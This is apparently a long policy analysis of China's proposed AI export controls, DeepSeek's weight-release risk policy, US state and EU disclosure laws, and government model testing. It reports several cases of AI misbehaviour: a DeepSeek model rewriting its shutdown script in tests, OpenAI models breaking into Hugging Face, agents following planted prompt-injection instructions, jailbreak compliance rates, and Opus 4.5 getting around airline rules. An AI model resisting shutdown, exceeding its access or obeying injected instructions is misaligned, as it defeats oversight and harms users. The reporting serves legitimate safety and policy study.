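In a speech on July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI but also called for control over the technology. These aims conflict when a developer publishes weights, because nobody can recall them. Until the autumn, Chinese officials seem to have let developers decide whether to publish, perhaps because, as Webster argues, no model had yet worried officials enough to intervene. Meinhardt and colleagues had warned in December 2025 that the state might not keep supporting open weights.

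*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Beijing tends to favour growth when it thinks Chinese technology is behind and to tighten control when it feels strong. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Beijing gave companies more freedom so that they could catch up. DeepSeek-R1 restored its confidence in early 2025, which on this pattern should have led to more control. But the economy was also weak, and Singer and Sheehan expected the combination to make Beijing's next moves unusually hard to predict. The export rules that the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed in October 2026 combine the two approaches. They would place the weights of the largest models under export control but give developers an easy way to publish them.

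### The October draft

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed on October 16, 2026 to add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (Announcement No. 48). Of these, 23 are in AI and the rest are in biotechnology and solar power. In recent years the ministries have mostly used the catalogue to control exports of technology for processing rare earths, magnets and battery materials, according to ChinaTalk (2026). Other countries depend on China for all of these.

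Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. Jincheng Tongda & Neal count six prohibited AI technologies and 17 restricted ones. The prohibited group includes AI that writes and disguises malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure. It also includes models offered as services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive class under its data law. The restricted group ranges from tools for finding software flaws to some chip designs and the translation of minority languages.

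Training on "important data", the class below core data, would also make a model restricted. The draft makes an exception if such data are no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer meets several conditions, including that the model must not reproduce them in its answers. A company could therefore need a licence to export weights even if the data never left China. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a company had applied this rule honestly, because the leading Chinese developers don't publish their training data.

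For most developers, the important entry is the one on the core technology of large models. It covers the weights and also much that developers normally keep private, such as source code, training methods and key checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A model comes under this entry if it meets any one of three tests:

- **Compute:** its developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations.
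- **Size:** it has at least two trillion parameters.
- **Ranking:** it is among the world's top ten in public evaluations at the time of export.

The compute figure matches the one in Biden's 2023 order and the abandoned American diffusion rule. MOFCOM has said it drew on international practice.

### The tests applied to real models

ChinaTalk gives the compute estimates and identifies the models above two trillion parameters. *DeepSeek Releases V4 Preview* gives the sizes of the two DeepSeek models.

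| Model | Parameters | Compute test | Size test | Ranking test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Not met | Met | Not needed |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | Not met | Met | Not needed |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Not met | Not met | Depends on the ranking |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | Not met | Not met | Unlikely, except on a narrow ranking |

No Chinese model released by October 20 came near the compute threshold. Epoch AI's estimates put the largest training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of what the test requires. Chinese laboratories are short of chips, and many of them save computing power with a design called mixture of experts, in which the model uses only a small part of its network for each piece of text. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time. By the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, it would reach the threshold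 only after training on

D = 10^26 / (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 340 trillion

pieces of text. A model that used two trillion parameters at every step would get there after about eight trillion.

So for now the size test matters much more. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models that meet it: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Meituan and Xiaomi had nothing above two trillion parameters in October, though their next models may well be larger. The fixed threshold makes the test easy to apply but also easy to avoid, since a laboratory can build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

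The ranking test is far vaguer. It relies on "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms, which may rank models by overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or other qualities. The draft doesn't name any particular ranking. When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April, The Decoder reported that it led all open-weight models on one Artificial Analysis benchmark, but that doesn't show it would rank in the top ten with closed models included. DeepSeek put V4-Pro three to six months behind the frontier. V4-Flash probably wouldn't make the top ten on ability, but a small, cheap model could still be among the ten most used in the world. Rankings also change quickly, so a model that needs no licence when its developer prepares to export it could need one a month later.

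These results are mainly a guide to future models, because the draft excludes technology that has entered the public domain and the weights of all the models in the table are already public. Moonshot might still need a licence to give a foreign partner Kimi K3's unpublished training code.

### Registration before the licences

One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since October 16, companies have had to register with MOFCOM before exporting any technology on the draft list, including exports that they had begun but not completed. They must register if they:

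- transfer ownership of the technology abroad;
- license it for use abroad;
- pass ownership or control of it to a foreign person or company;
- do anything else that MOFCOM later specifies.

The exporter decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) describes registration as a filing, not an approval, so exporters notify MOFCOM in advance but do not need its permission. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such a register, and suggests that MOFCOM wants better data before deciding what to license.

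The condition about foreign control is probably partly a response to the sale of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to be bought by Meta. A Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. A licence requirement would let officials block a similar sale as a technology export, wherever the company was headquartered.

The list of conditions doesn't mention posting weights on a public website, but an open licence does permit people abroad to use the model. ChinaTalk noticed that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which would fit an upload. Developers also seem to think the rules cover uploads. On October 22, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax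 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

DeepSeek's registration is slightly puzzling because none of its models had two trillion parameters. It may have expected the ranking test or one of the other entries, such as those on AI agents, to apply. It may also have registered to be safe, since a company gains little by disputing the requirement with a ministry.

The public could comment on the draft until November 15. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) appeared on November 20 but was evidently written before that deadline. It treats the licence requirements as proposals and calls their scope "unsettled". Registration continues until a revised catalogue takes effect.

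### How the draft treats a new open release

Early readers of the draft disagreed on whether a developer needed a licence to publish a large new model. The confusion comes from two neighbouring statements in MOFCOM's official questions and answers. One is that technology already made public, through an open release or an academic paper, is outside the controls. The other is that open-sourcing a restricted technology qualifies for "automatic licensing", under which companies should generally be able to export as soon as they report.

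A model's first release would need the automatic licence because the model isn't public yet. This is also the interpretation of the draft in National Law Review. The alternative makes little sense, because MOFCOM would have had no reason to offer a licence for open-sourcing if uploading a model were enough to take it outside the controls.

The table shows the proposed treatment of a restricted model, depending on how people abroad get it.

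| Route | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| App, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls, but the draft doesn't define "lightweight" |
| The developer's own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence if the risk is fairly controllable |
| A customer's servers abroad | Ordinary export licence |
| First publication of the weights | Automatic licence |
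| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

If Moonshot built a three-trillion-parameter successor to Kimi K3, it would therefore need a licence before posting the weights. Once the weights were public, anyone could share them without a licence. A model trained on core data could not get an automatic licence, because automatic licensing covers only restricted technologies. MOFCOM has yet to define who qualifies for an automatic licence and how to apply, so it is unclear whether officials could refuse one.

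The draft treats hosted services in almost the opposite way to the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which restricted foreigners' use of models on Anthropic's servers. MOFCOM asks whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and a foreign customer who sends questions to a server in China receives only answers. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that a developer would be exporting a restricted model if it moved the weights to its own data centre abroad, even if no other company received a copy.

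ChinaTalk observes that the exclusion for public technology gives developers a reason to publish large models before the final rules arrive. There is little sign that Moonshot hurried or that registration delayed it. The company published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, twelve days after the release date given by The Next Web. The gap was eleven days for Kimi K3 in July, before registration existed.

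### DeepSeek sets its own conditions

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic-risk policy, which includes conditions for releasing weights. In July its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had reportedly told investors that DeepSeek would open even its most powerful models. АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* (2026) takes that remark from Russian retellings, so the wording is uncertain, but the change of position is clear enough. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that DeepSeek remains committed to open weights in general and has not announced that it will close any particular model.

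The policy separates two decisions. Approval to offer a model on DeepSeek's website or through its programming interface no longer implies approval to publish the weights. For each model, DeepSeek will assess four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical and biological threats;
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving people on a large scale;
- loss of control, including models that copy or improve themselves.

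In each area, it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models available through an API. The result places the model in one of three tiers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describe these tiers in similar terms.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
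|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without filters, approval by the ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | No publication unless the red-line analysis shows a sufficient margin of safety; approval by the ethics committee |

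A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. If the company can't show a margin of safety, it may delay releasing the weights, publish a different version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

DeepSeek will test models intended for download without the filters that protect its hosted service. Testing only the filtered version can greatly understate how often a downloaded model behaves unsafely. About a week before DeepSeek published the policy, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them.

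Suppose that DeepSeek's next model is better at hacking than any open model but still behind the best closed ones, and unremarkable in the other three areas. Its hacking ability alone would put it in L2, even if its overall score were modest. If the ethics committee approved it and DeepSeek published the weights, it would become the new standard for comparison. A model slightly worse at hacking could then be released under L1, without the extra analysis that L2 requires.

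Comparing a new model with existing ones is reasonable if the aim is to limit the danger each release adds, since a model weaker than what people can already download adds relatively little. But the standard rises whenever any company, including a less careful competitor, publishes a stronger model. The red lines are supposed to stay the same, but they rest mainly on expert judgment and have no fixed numerical limits. L3 may not affect DeepSeek for some time, given how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. The company could reach L3 sooner if American laboratories kept more of their best models off the market, because DeepSeek compares its models with those it can access through a programming interface.

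Outsiders will be able to check only part of this. DeepSeek promises a statement with each future release on the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing. It doesn't promise to publish the full analysis behind a margin of safety, which is the evidence readers would most want for an L3 model. According to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*, the ethics committee will have at least seven members and may include outside experts, but all the members could be employees. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams evaluating safety must be independent of those managing releases, which should help somewhat.

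Even so, the policy improves considerably on DeepSeek's earlier practice. When the company released V3.2 in December 2025, its documentation did not mention any safety tests before release, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted at the time. DeepSeek might have run such tests without disclosing them, but nobody outside the company could tell. Under the new policy, releasing a model without any account of the risks would at least break a public commitment.

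### Other laboratories hold back

Like DeepSeek, other Chinese companies have become more careful. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights, and Tencent did the same with Hy4. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Alibaba has also released advanced models with weaker hacking ability.

Alibaba has also withheld the weights of its strongest model. On August 13, 2026, it published the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, the same day DeepSeek launched the official version of V4 Pro. In *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*, Lv (2026) saw this as part of a wider move towards open flagship models. Three months later, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, Bloomberg reported. By early December it had released the weights of the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek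 sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

Alibaba may have kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private for reasons other than Announcement 48. It had also kept the weights of its 2025 flagship, Qwen3-Max, private, so the open release in August may have been the exception. Alibaba also runs a large cloud business and can earn more from a model that customers have to rent from it.

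Official warnings about AI have also become stronger. In September 2026 the standards committee TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Actualno reports that this was the first version to warn that the most powerful models may get around their safeguards and resist being switched off, and it describes DeepSeek's policy as a direct result. The timing is consistent with this, and DeepSeek lists loss of control among its four risks. But DeepSeek also drew on red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so researchers may have influenced the policy as much as officials did.

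### Safety, business or leverage

MOFCOM first justifies the draft on safety grounds, warning that criminal groups or other non-state actors could use AI-written malicious code against infrastructure, defence or government systems. This risk explains the ban on exporting such tools quite well. It is a much less convincing reason to control large models in general, because parameter counts and training compute are crude measures of danger, and a model could enter the global top ten because it is popular.

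The choice of routes is an even bigger problem for the safety explanation. A company would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model at one hospital in Brazil, but would get an automatic licence to give the same weights permanently to everyone on earth. Officials who were mainly afraid of misuse would surely give the hospital installation the automatic licence and the public release the ordinary one, since they can investigate a single hospital.

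The arrangement makes more sense as protection for Chinese companies' technology. A private transfer can give one foreign buyer something that Chinese competitors don't have, and the Manus deal would have given Meta a whole company. An open release gives everyone the same weights. Such releases have won Chinese developers users and a good reputation abroad, though they have also meant giving up some revenue. ChinaTalk groups the large-model entry with the controls that mainly protect intellectual property, but notes that Xi considers such protection part of national security.

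Officials began work on the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading firms, according to the state media account summarised in etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). Two Beijing lawyers quoted there said the ministries had adjusted the technical limits since an early version and adopted several of the companies' suggestions. The account doesn't identify those suggestions, but developers who depend on open releases had an obvious interest in the automatic licence.

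The strategic explanation is that China wants something to bargain with. A commentary on the Hong Kong site HK01 argues that Beijing used to worry about other countries cutting off its supplies and now has technology to withhold, as a counterweight to American controls on chips. MOFCOM denies that the revision targets any country. China has used the catalogue for rare earths and batteries, which gives the argument some support, but open models are a poor bargaining tool. China can't refuse an American company weights that are already on a public website, and if it withheld new ones from everybody, it would also disappoint the countries it wants as partners. MOFCOM has promised easier technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, the Shanghai-based body that China is promoting.

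China would have to get its leverage from future models, which it could do through the automatic licence. Officials could make the licence harder or slower to get without changing the list. If the final rules let them refuse an open release, China would have a formal power to block weights before publication, whereas the American review reportedly excludes open models.

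## What developers must disclose and what they do disclose

DeepSeek's promise to publish a risk statement with each new model is voluntary. The leading American developers have made similar promises, and California has turned some of them into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

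### Whom the state laws cover

California's and New York's laws both define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. Most of the important duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York had planned a different test that included the cost of training but switched to California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

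Neither law exempts foreign companies, but the compute threshold excludes Chinese ones for now, since Epoch AI estimated in October that the largest Chinese training runs used about a fifth of that amount. A company that downloads Kimi K3 and fine-tunes it lightly doesn't become a frontier developer either, because the definition depends on the computing power the company itself used.

An older California law may reach further. According to the legislative summary in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), it requires developers to post documentation about their training data for generative AI systems that Californians can use. As written, that requirement would apply to Moonshot.

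### What the public sees and what only officials see

The table compares SB 53 with the final text of the RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | Public, reviewed every year | Public, reviewed every year |
| Report on each new or substantially modified model | Public, by the time of release | Public, by the time of release |
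| Risks from the company's internal use of its models (large developers) | Officials only, normally every three months | Officials only, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Officials only, within 15 days | Officials only, within 72 hours |
| Incidents that could soon kill or seriously injure someone | A suitable authority, within 24 hours | A suitable authority, within 24 hours |
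| Ownership of large developers | No duty | Filed with officials, who publish a list of the developers |
| Officials' yearly summary of incidents, without names | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In the framework, a company explains how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects unreleased weights. A smaller frontier developer's report on a new model has to give only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Neither law requires a developer to reveal the model's architecture, its size or the computing power used to train it.

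"Catastrophic" applies only when a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and they must keep the full version for five years. The White House gave a comparable explanation for its 60 withheld pages only after a lawsuit. But companies make the redactions themselves, and readers can't easily tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or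 hides an embarrassing result.

The penalties are small for large developers, since a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of their yearly revenue. Smaller frontier developers have duties under both laws, but the main civil penalties apply only to large ones.

The incident rules leave out some events that most people would expect them to cover. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion. Without such harm, the break-in would count as a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if a model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to tell California about the break-in, although it did publish a report. Similarly, a company must report the theft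 of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, says the state still needs to make sure officials receive enough information about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports.

Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 forbids companies from punishing staff who warn officials about a catastrophic risk, but it covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objects that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. "Illusion" may be a little strong, because an engineer on another team can still report a breach of SB 53 under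 California's general whistleblower law. However, that law mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, so the engineer would be less protected when warning about a danger that broke no rule. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

### Open weights under the state laws

Both laws define deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". That plainly includes posting the weights, and neither law exempts open models. An American company that published a frontier model would have to provide the same report as one that launched a chatbot, by the time it uploaded the model.

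The duties work less well for open models once a developer releases the weights. The rule on protecting weights covers only unreleased weights, and a developer must report only the incidents it discovers, so it may never report an incident involving someone else's copy of the model.

The California and New York laws cover open models, which the federal review reportedly excludes. But neither state can use its law to delay a release. A company must describe the danger but may still publish the weights.

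### Federal attempts to replace the state laws

The technology industry prefers a single national rule, and the Trump administration has tried several ways to get one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

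In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. SB 53 remains in force, and the administration's legal theory is largely untested because Colorado rewrote its AI law before a court could rule on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

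The most serious attempt at a statute is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. It would go well beyond the state laws it was meant to replace, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan:

- Large developers would publish a framework that met federal minimum requirements and undergo a yearly independent audit, with a redacted version made public.
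- Very large developers would also hire a federally licensed organisation to assess their safety measures continuously, with access to unredacted records.
- Penalties would run to $1 million per violation per day, so a month's delay could cost $30 million.

The bill's definition of a large developer takes spending into account. A company with $200 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI development spending over three years would count as large under the bill but not under California law.

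It would also replace the kind of order that took Fable 5 offline in June with one that includes protections Anthropic did not receive. The Commerce Secretary could restrict a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless officials made a new finding. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

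The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The clause was aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On November 19, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. Obernolte had not agreed to the proposal, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. The full revised text was not public at the end of November.

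The new Democratic majorities improve the chances of Trahan's version, but Trump would probably have to sign it, and the White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Developers will therefore probably have to comply with the state laws in 2027.

### One set of European duties for both countries

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Unlike the state laws, it therefore requires the same documents from OpenAI and DeepSeek:

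- technical documentation, including the model's design, training data and compute, for regulators who ask for it;
- information for businesses that build on the model;
- a policy for complying with copyright law;
- a public summary of the training data.

These duties began to apply to new models in August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

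Developers of open models don't have to provide the first two items if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. They must still provide the copyright policy and the data summary, which are hard to work out from the weights. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

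DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion pieces of training text. By the usual rule of thumb, its main training run took about

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

a third of the European threshold. The largest Chinese runs are now at roughly twice the threshold. Europe's fullest disclosure duties therefore apply to some Chinese models that are far too small for SB 53. Most of what regulators receive stays confidential, however, so European officials may learn a good deal about a Chinese model that the public doesn't.

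A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Because developers can't easily monitor open models after release, the code puts more weight on safeguards beforehand and on warning the businesses that build on the models, according to Özcan and colleagues. The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral, but no Chinese developers. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

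### How much developers publish

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures what companies actually disclose. Its December 2025 edition used 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. They cover how a company built its model, what the model can do, and how the company distributes it and tracks its use. If a company didn't submit a report, the researchers looked for the information themselves.

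| Developer | Country | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | United States | 95 |
| Writer | United States | 72 |
| Anthropic | United States | 46 |
| Google | United States | 41 |
| Amazon | United States | 39 |
| OpenAI | United States | 35 |
| DeepSeek | China | 32 |
| Meta | United States | 31 |
| Alibaba | China | 26 |
| xAI | United States | 14 |
| Midjourney | United States | 14 |

The American companies averaged 43 and the two Chinese companies averaged 29. But nearly all of the difference comes from IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses. Without them, the American average is 31.

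Open weights also don't reliably predict a company's score on the index. IBM scored highest with an open-weight model, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which had built their reputations on open weights, scored below Anthropic and OpenAI. The index counts very different facts equally, so a company can score well without revealing what a safety regulator would most want to know.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for much stricter control of AI, graded eight companies on safety in the same month. A panel of experts judged their published policies and other evidence, such as risk assessments and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba a D−. At the time, none of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework for its most powerful models, so DeepSeek's new policy would probably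 improve its grade. Nationality doesn't fully explain the grades, though, since xAI and Meta, both American, did no better than Z.ai and DeepSeek.

### A system card beside a technical report

Developers publish two main kinds of document about a new model. A system card mainly covers safety tests and known problems, while a technical report explains how the developer built the model. Anthropic released the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 with a system card in November 2025, about a week before DeepSeek released its open-weight V3.2 with a technical report. Both models came out before SB 53 took effect.

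| | Claude Opus 4.5 system card | DeepSeek-V3.2 technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Almost nothing; no parameter count | A detailed account of a new attention method, with equations |
| Data | The kinds of source, such as public web pages, contractors' work and data from users who agreed | The amount of text in the added training, about 946 billion pieces, and the number of artificial tasks, but little on where the text came from |
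| Compute | No total | No total, but says the later training stage cost more than 10% as much as the first |
| Risk tests | Extensive, including biological weapons, hacking, and misleading or uncooperative behaviour | None |
| Incidents | Bad behaviour during tests, but no list of incidents among users | None |

DeepSeek's report is much more useful to an engineer who wants to build a similar model, while Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 is far more useful to someone deciding whether that model is safe to release. The card includes unflattering findings, such as a test in which Opus 4.5, playing a customer-service agent, found a way around an airline's rules on changing tickets.

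Outsiders can test V3.2 because they have its weights, but most users can't test a model for biological risks. Neither document would let a reader check what text the model was trained on.

### Whether disclosure becomes a formality

A company can keep publishing long documents without changing how it works. The state laws may encourage large developers to word their frameworks cautiously and promise little, because they can be fined for breaking them. New York tries to limit this by requiring companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California only requires them to describe their approach.

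Developers' past disclosures give some reason for concern. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. The framework didn't commit Meta to publishing one. The average score in the transparency index also fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The drop is limited evidence that companies became less open, because the researchers had made the criteria harder and added companies that publish little. It also came before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show that the law has failed.

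AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) nevertheless defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The laws give published promises some force. A company may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. New York is also preparing to enforce its law. Its attorney general announced an AI unit on November 17 and is hiring lawyers for it, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

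Both laws lack an outside check. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the final law doesn't. A bill to add outside verification to New York's law has gone to a State Assembly committee. Officials in both states can compare a company's documents with its incident reports, but they have no routine way to find out whether the company ran the tests it described.

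Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), a law signed in July 2026 requires these developers to hire an auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor will check whether the company followed its own framework. State officials will get the full report, and the public will get a redacted summary. Auditors may still hesitate to criticise a client, and a weak framework will be easy to follow, but a company that skipped a promised test will find it harder to hide that from an auditor who has seen its records.

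## Who tests whose models, and which results are published

Most of what the public knows about a model's abilities comes from its developer. CAISI in the United States and AISI in the United Kingdom also test models for their governments, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) slightly overstates the case in saying that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on outside testers the companies have picked. How much these government testers need the developer's help depends mainly on whether the model's weights are public.

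### How an official test is made

CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test V4 Pro in April 2026, since anyone could download the model. CAISI (2026) ran it on Nvidia chips in the cloud, with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

AISI needed much more cooperation to test OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026), it worked from November 10 to 13 with a pre-release version that had its cyber safeguards off. Ordinary customers don't get pre-release access or a version without those safeguards.

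| | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Not needed once the weights are public | The developer must grant access to anything beyond the public service |
| Where the model runs | On machines the tester owns or rents | Normally on the developer's servers |
| Safeguards | The tester can remove them | The developer has to agree to switch them off |
| Who can repeat the test | Anyone with the weights, enough chips and the test questions | Only testers with the same access, while the developer still offers that version |

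V4 Pro's weights are public, but outsiders can rerun only part of CAISI's evaluation because CAISI keeps the questions of one of its own benchmarks private.

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI published its first report under the AI Action Plan in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost all of them, with the largest gaps in hacking and software engineering.

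The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read while working for a user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on American frontier models, and some sent phishing emails or stole passwords in the simulation. When given a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This gap matters less than it seems, because a determined user can remove an open-weight model's refusals anyway. The agents' tendency to follow planted instructions is more important because it can harm users who aren't trying to misuse the model.

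In December 2025 CAISI reported on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it called the most capable Chinese model at its release. Kimi scored 40% on the hacking benchmark Cybench, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. It narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests. Few people were using it, and a month after release it had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek-R1 had at the same point.

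The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, 2026, explains its method best. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five subjects and combined them with a model from educational testing, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. By this measure, V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

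The gap varied a great deal by subject. These are some of the scores.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
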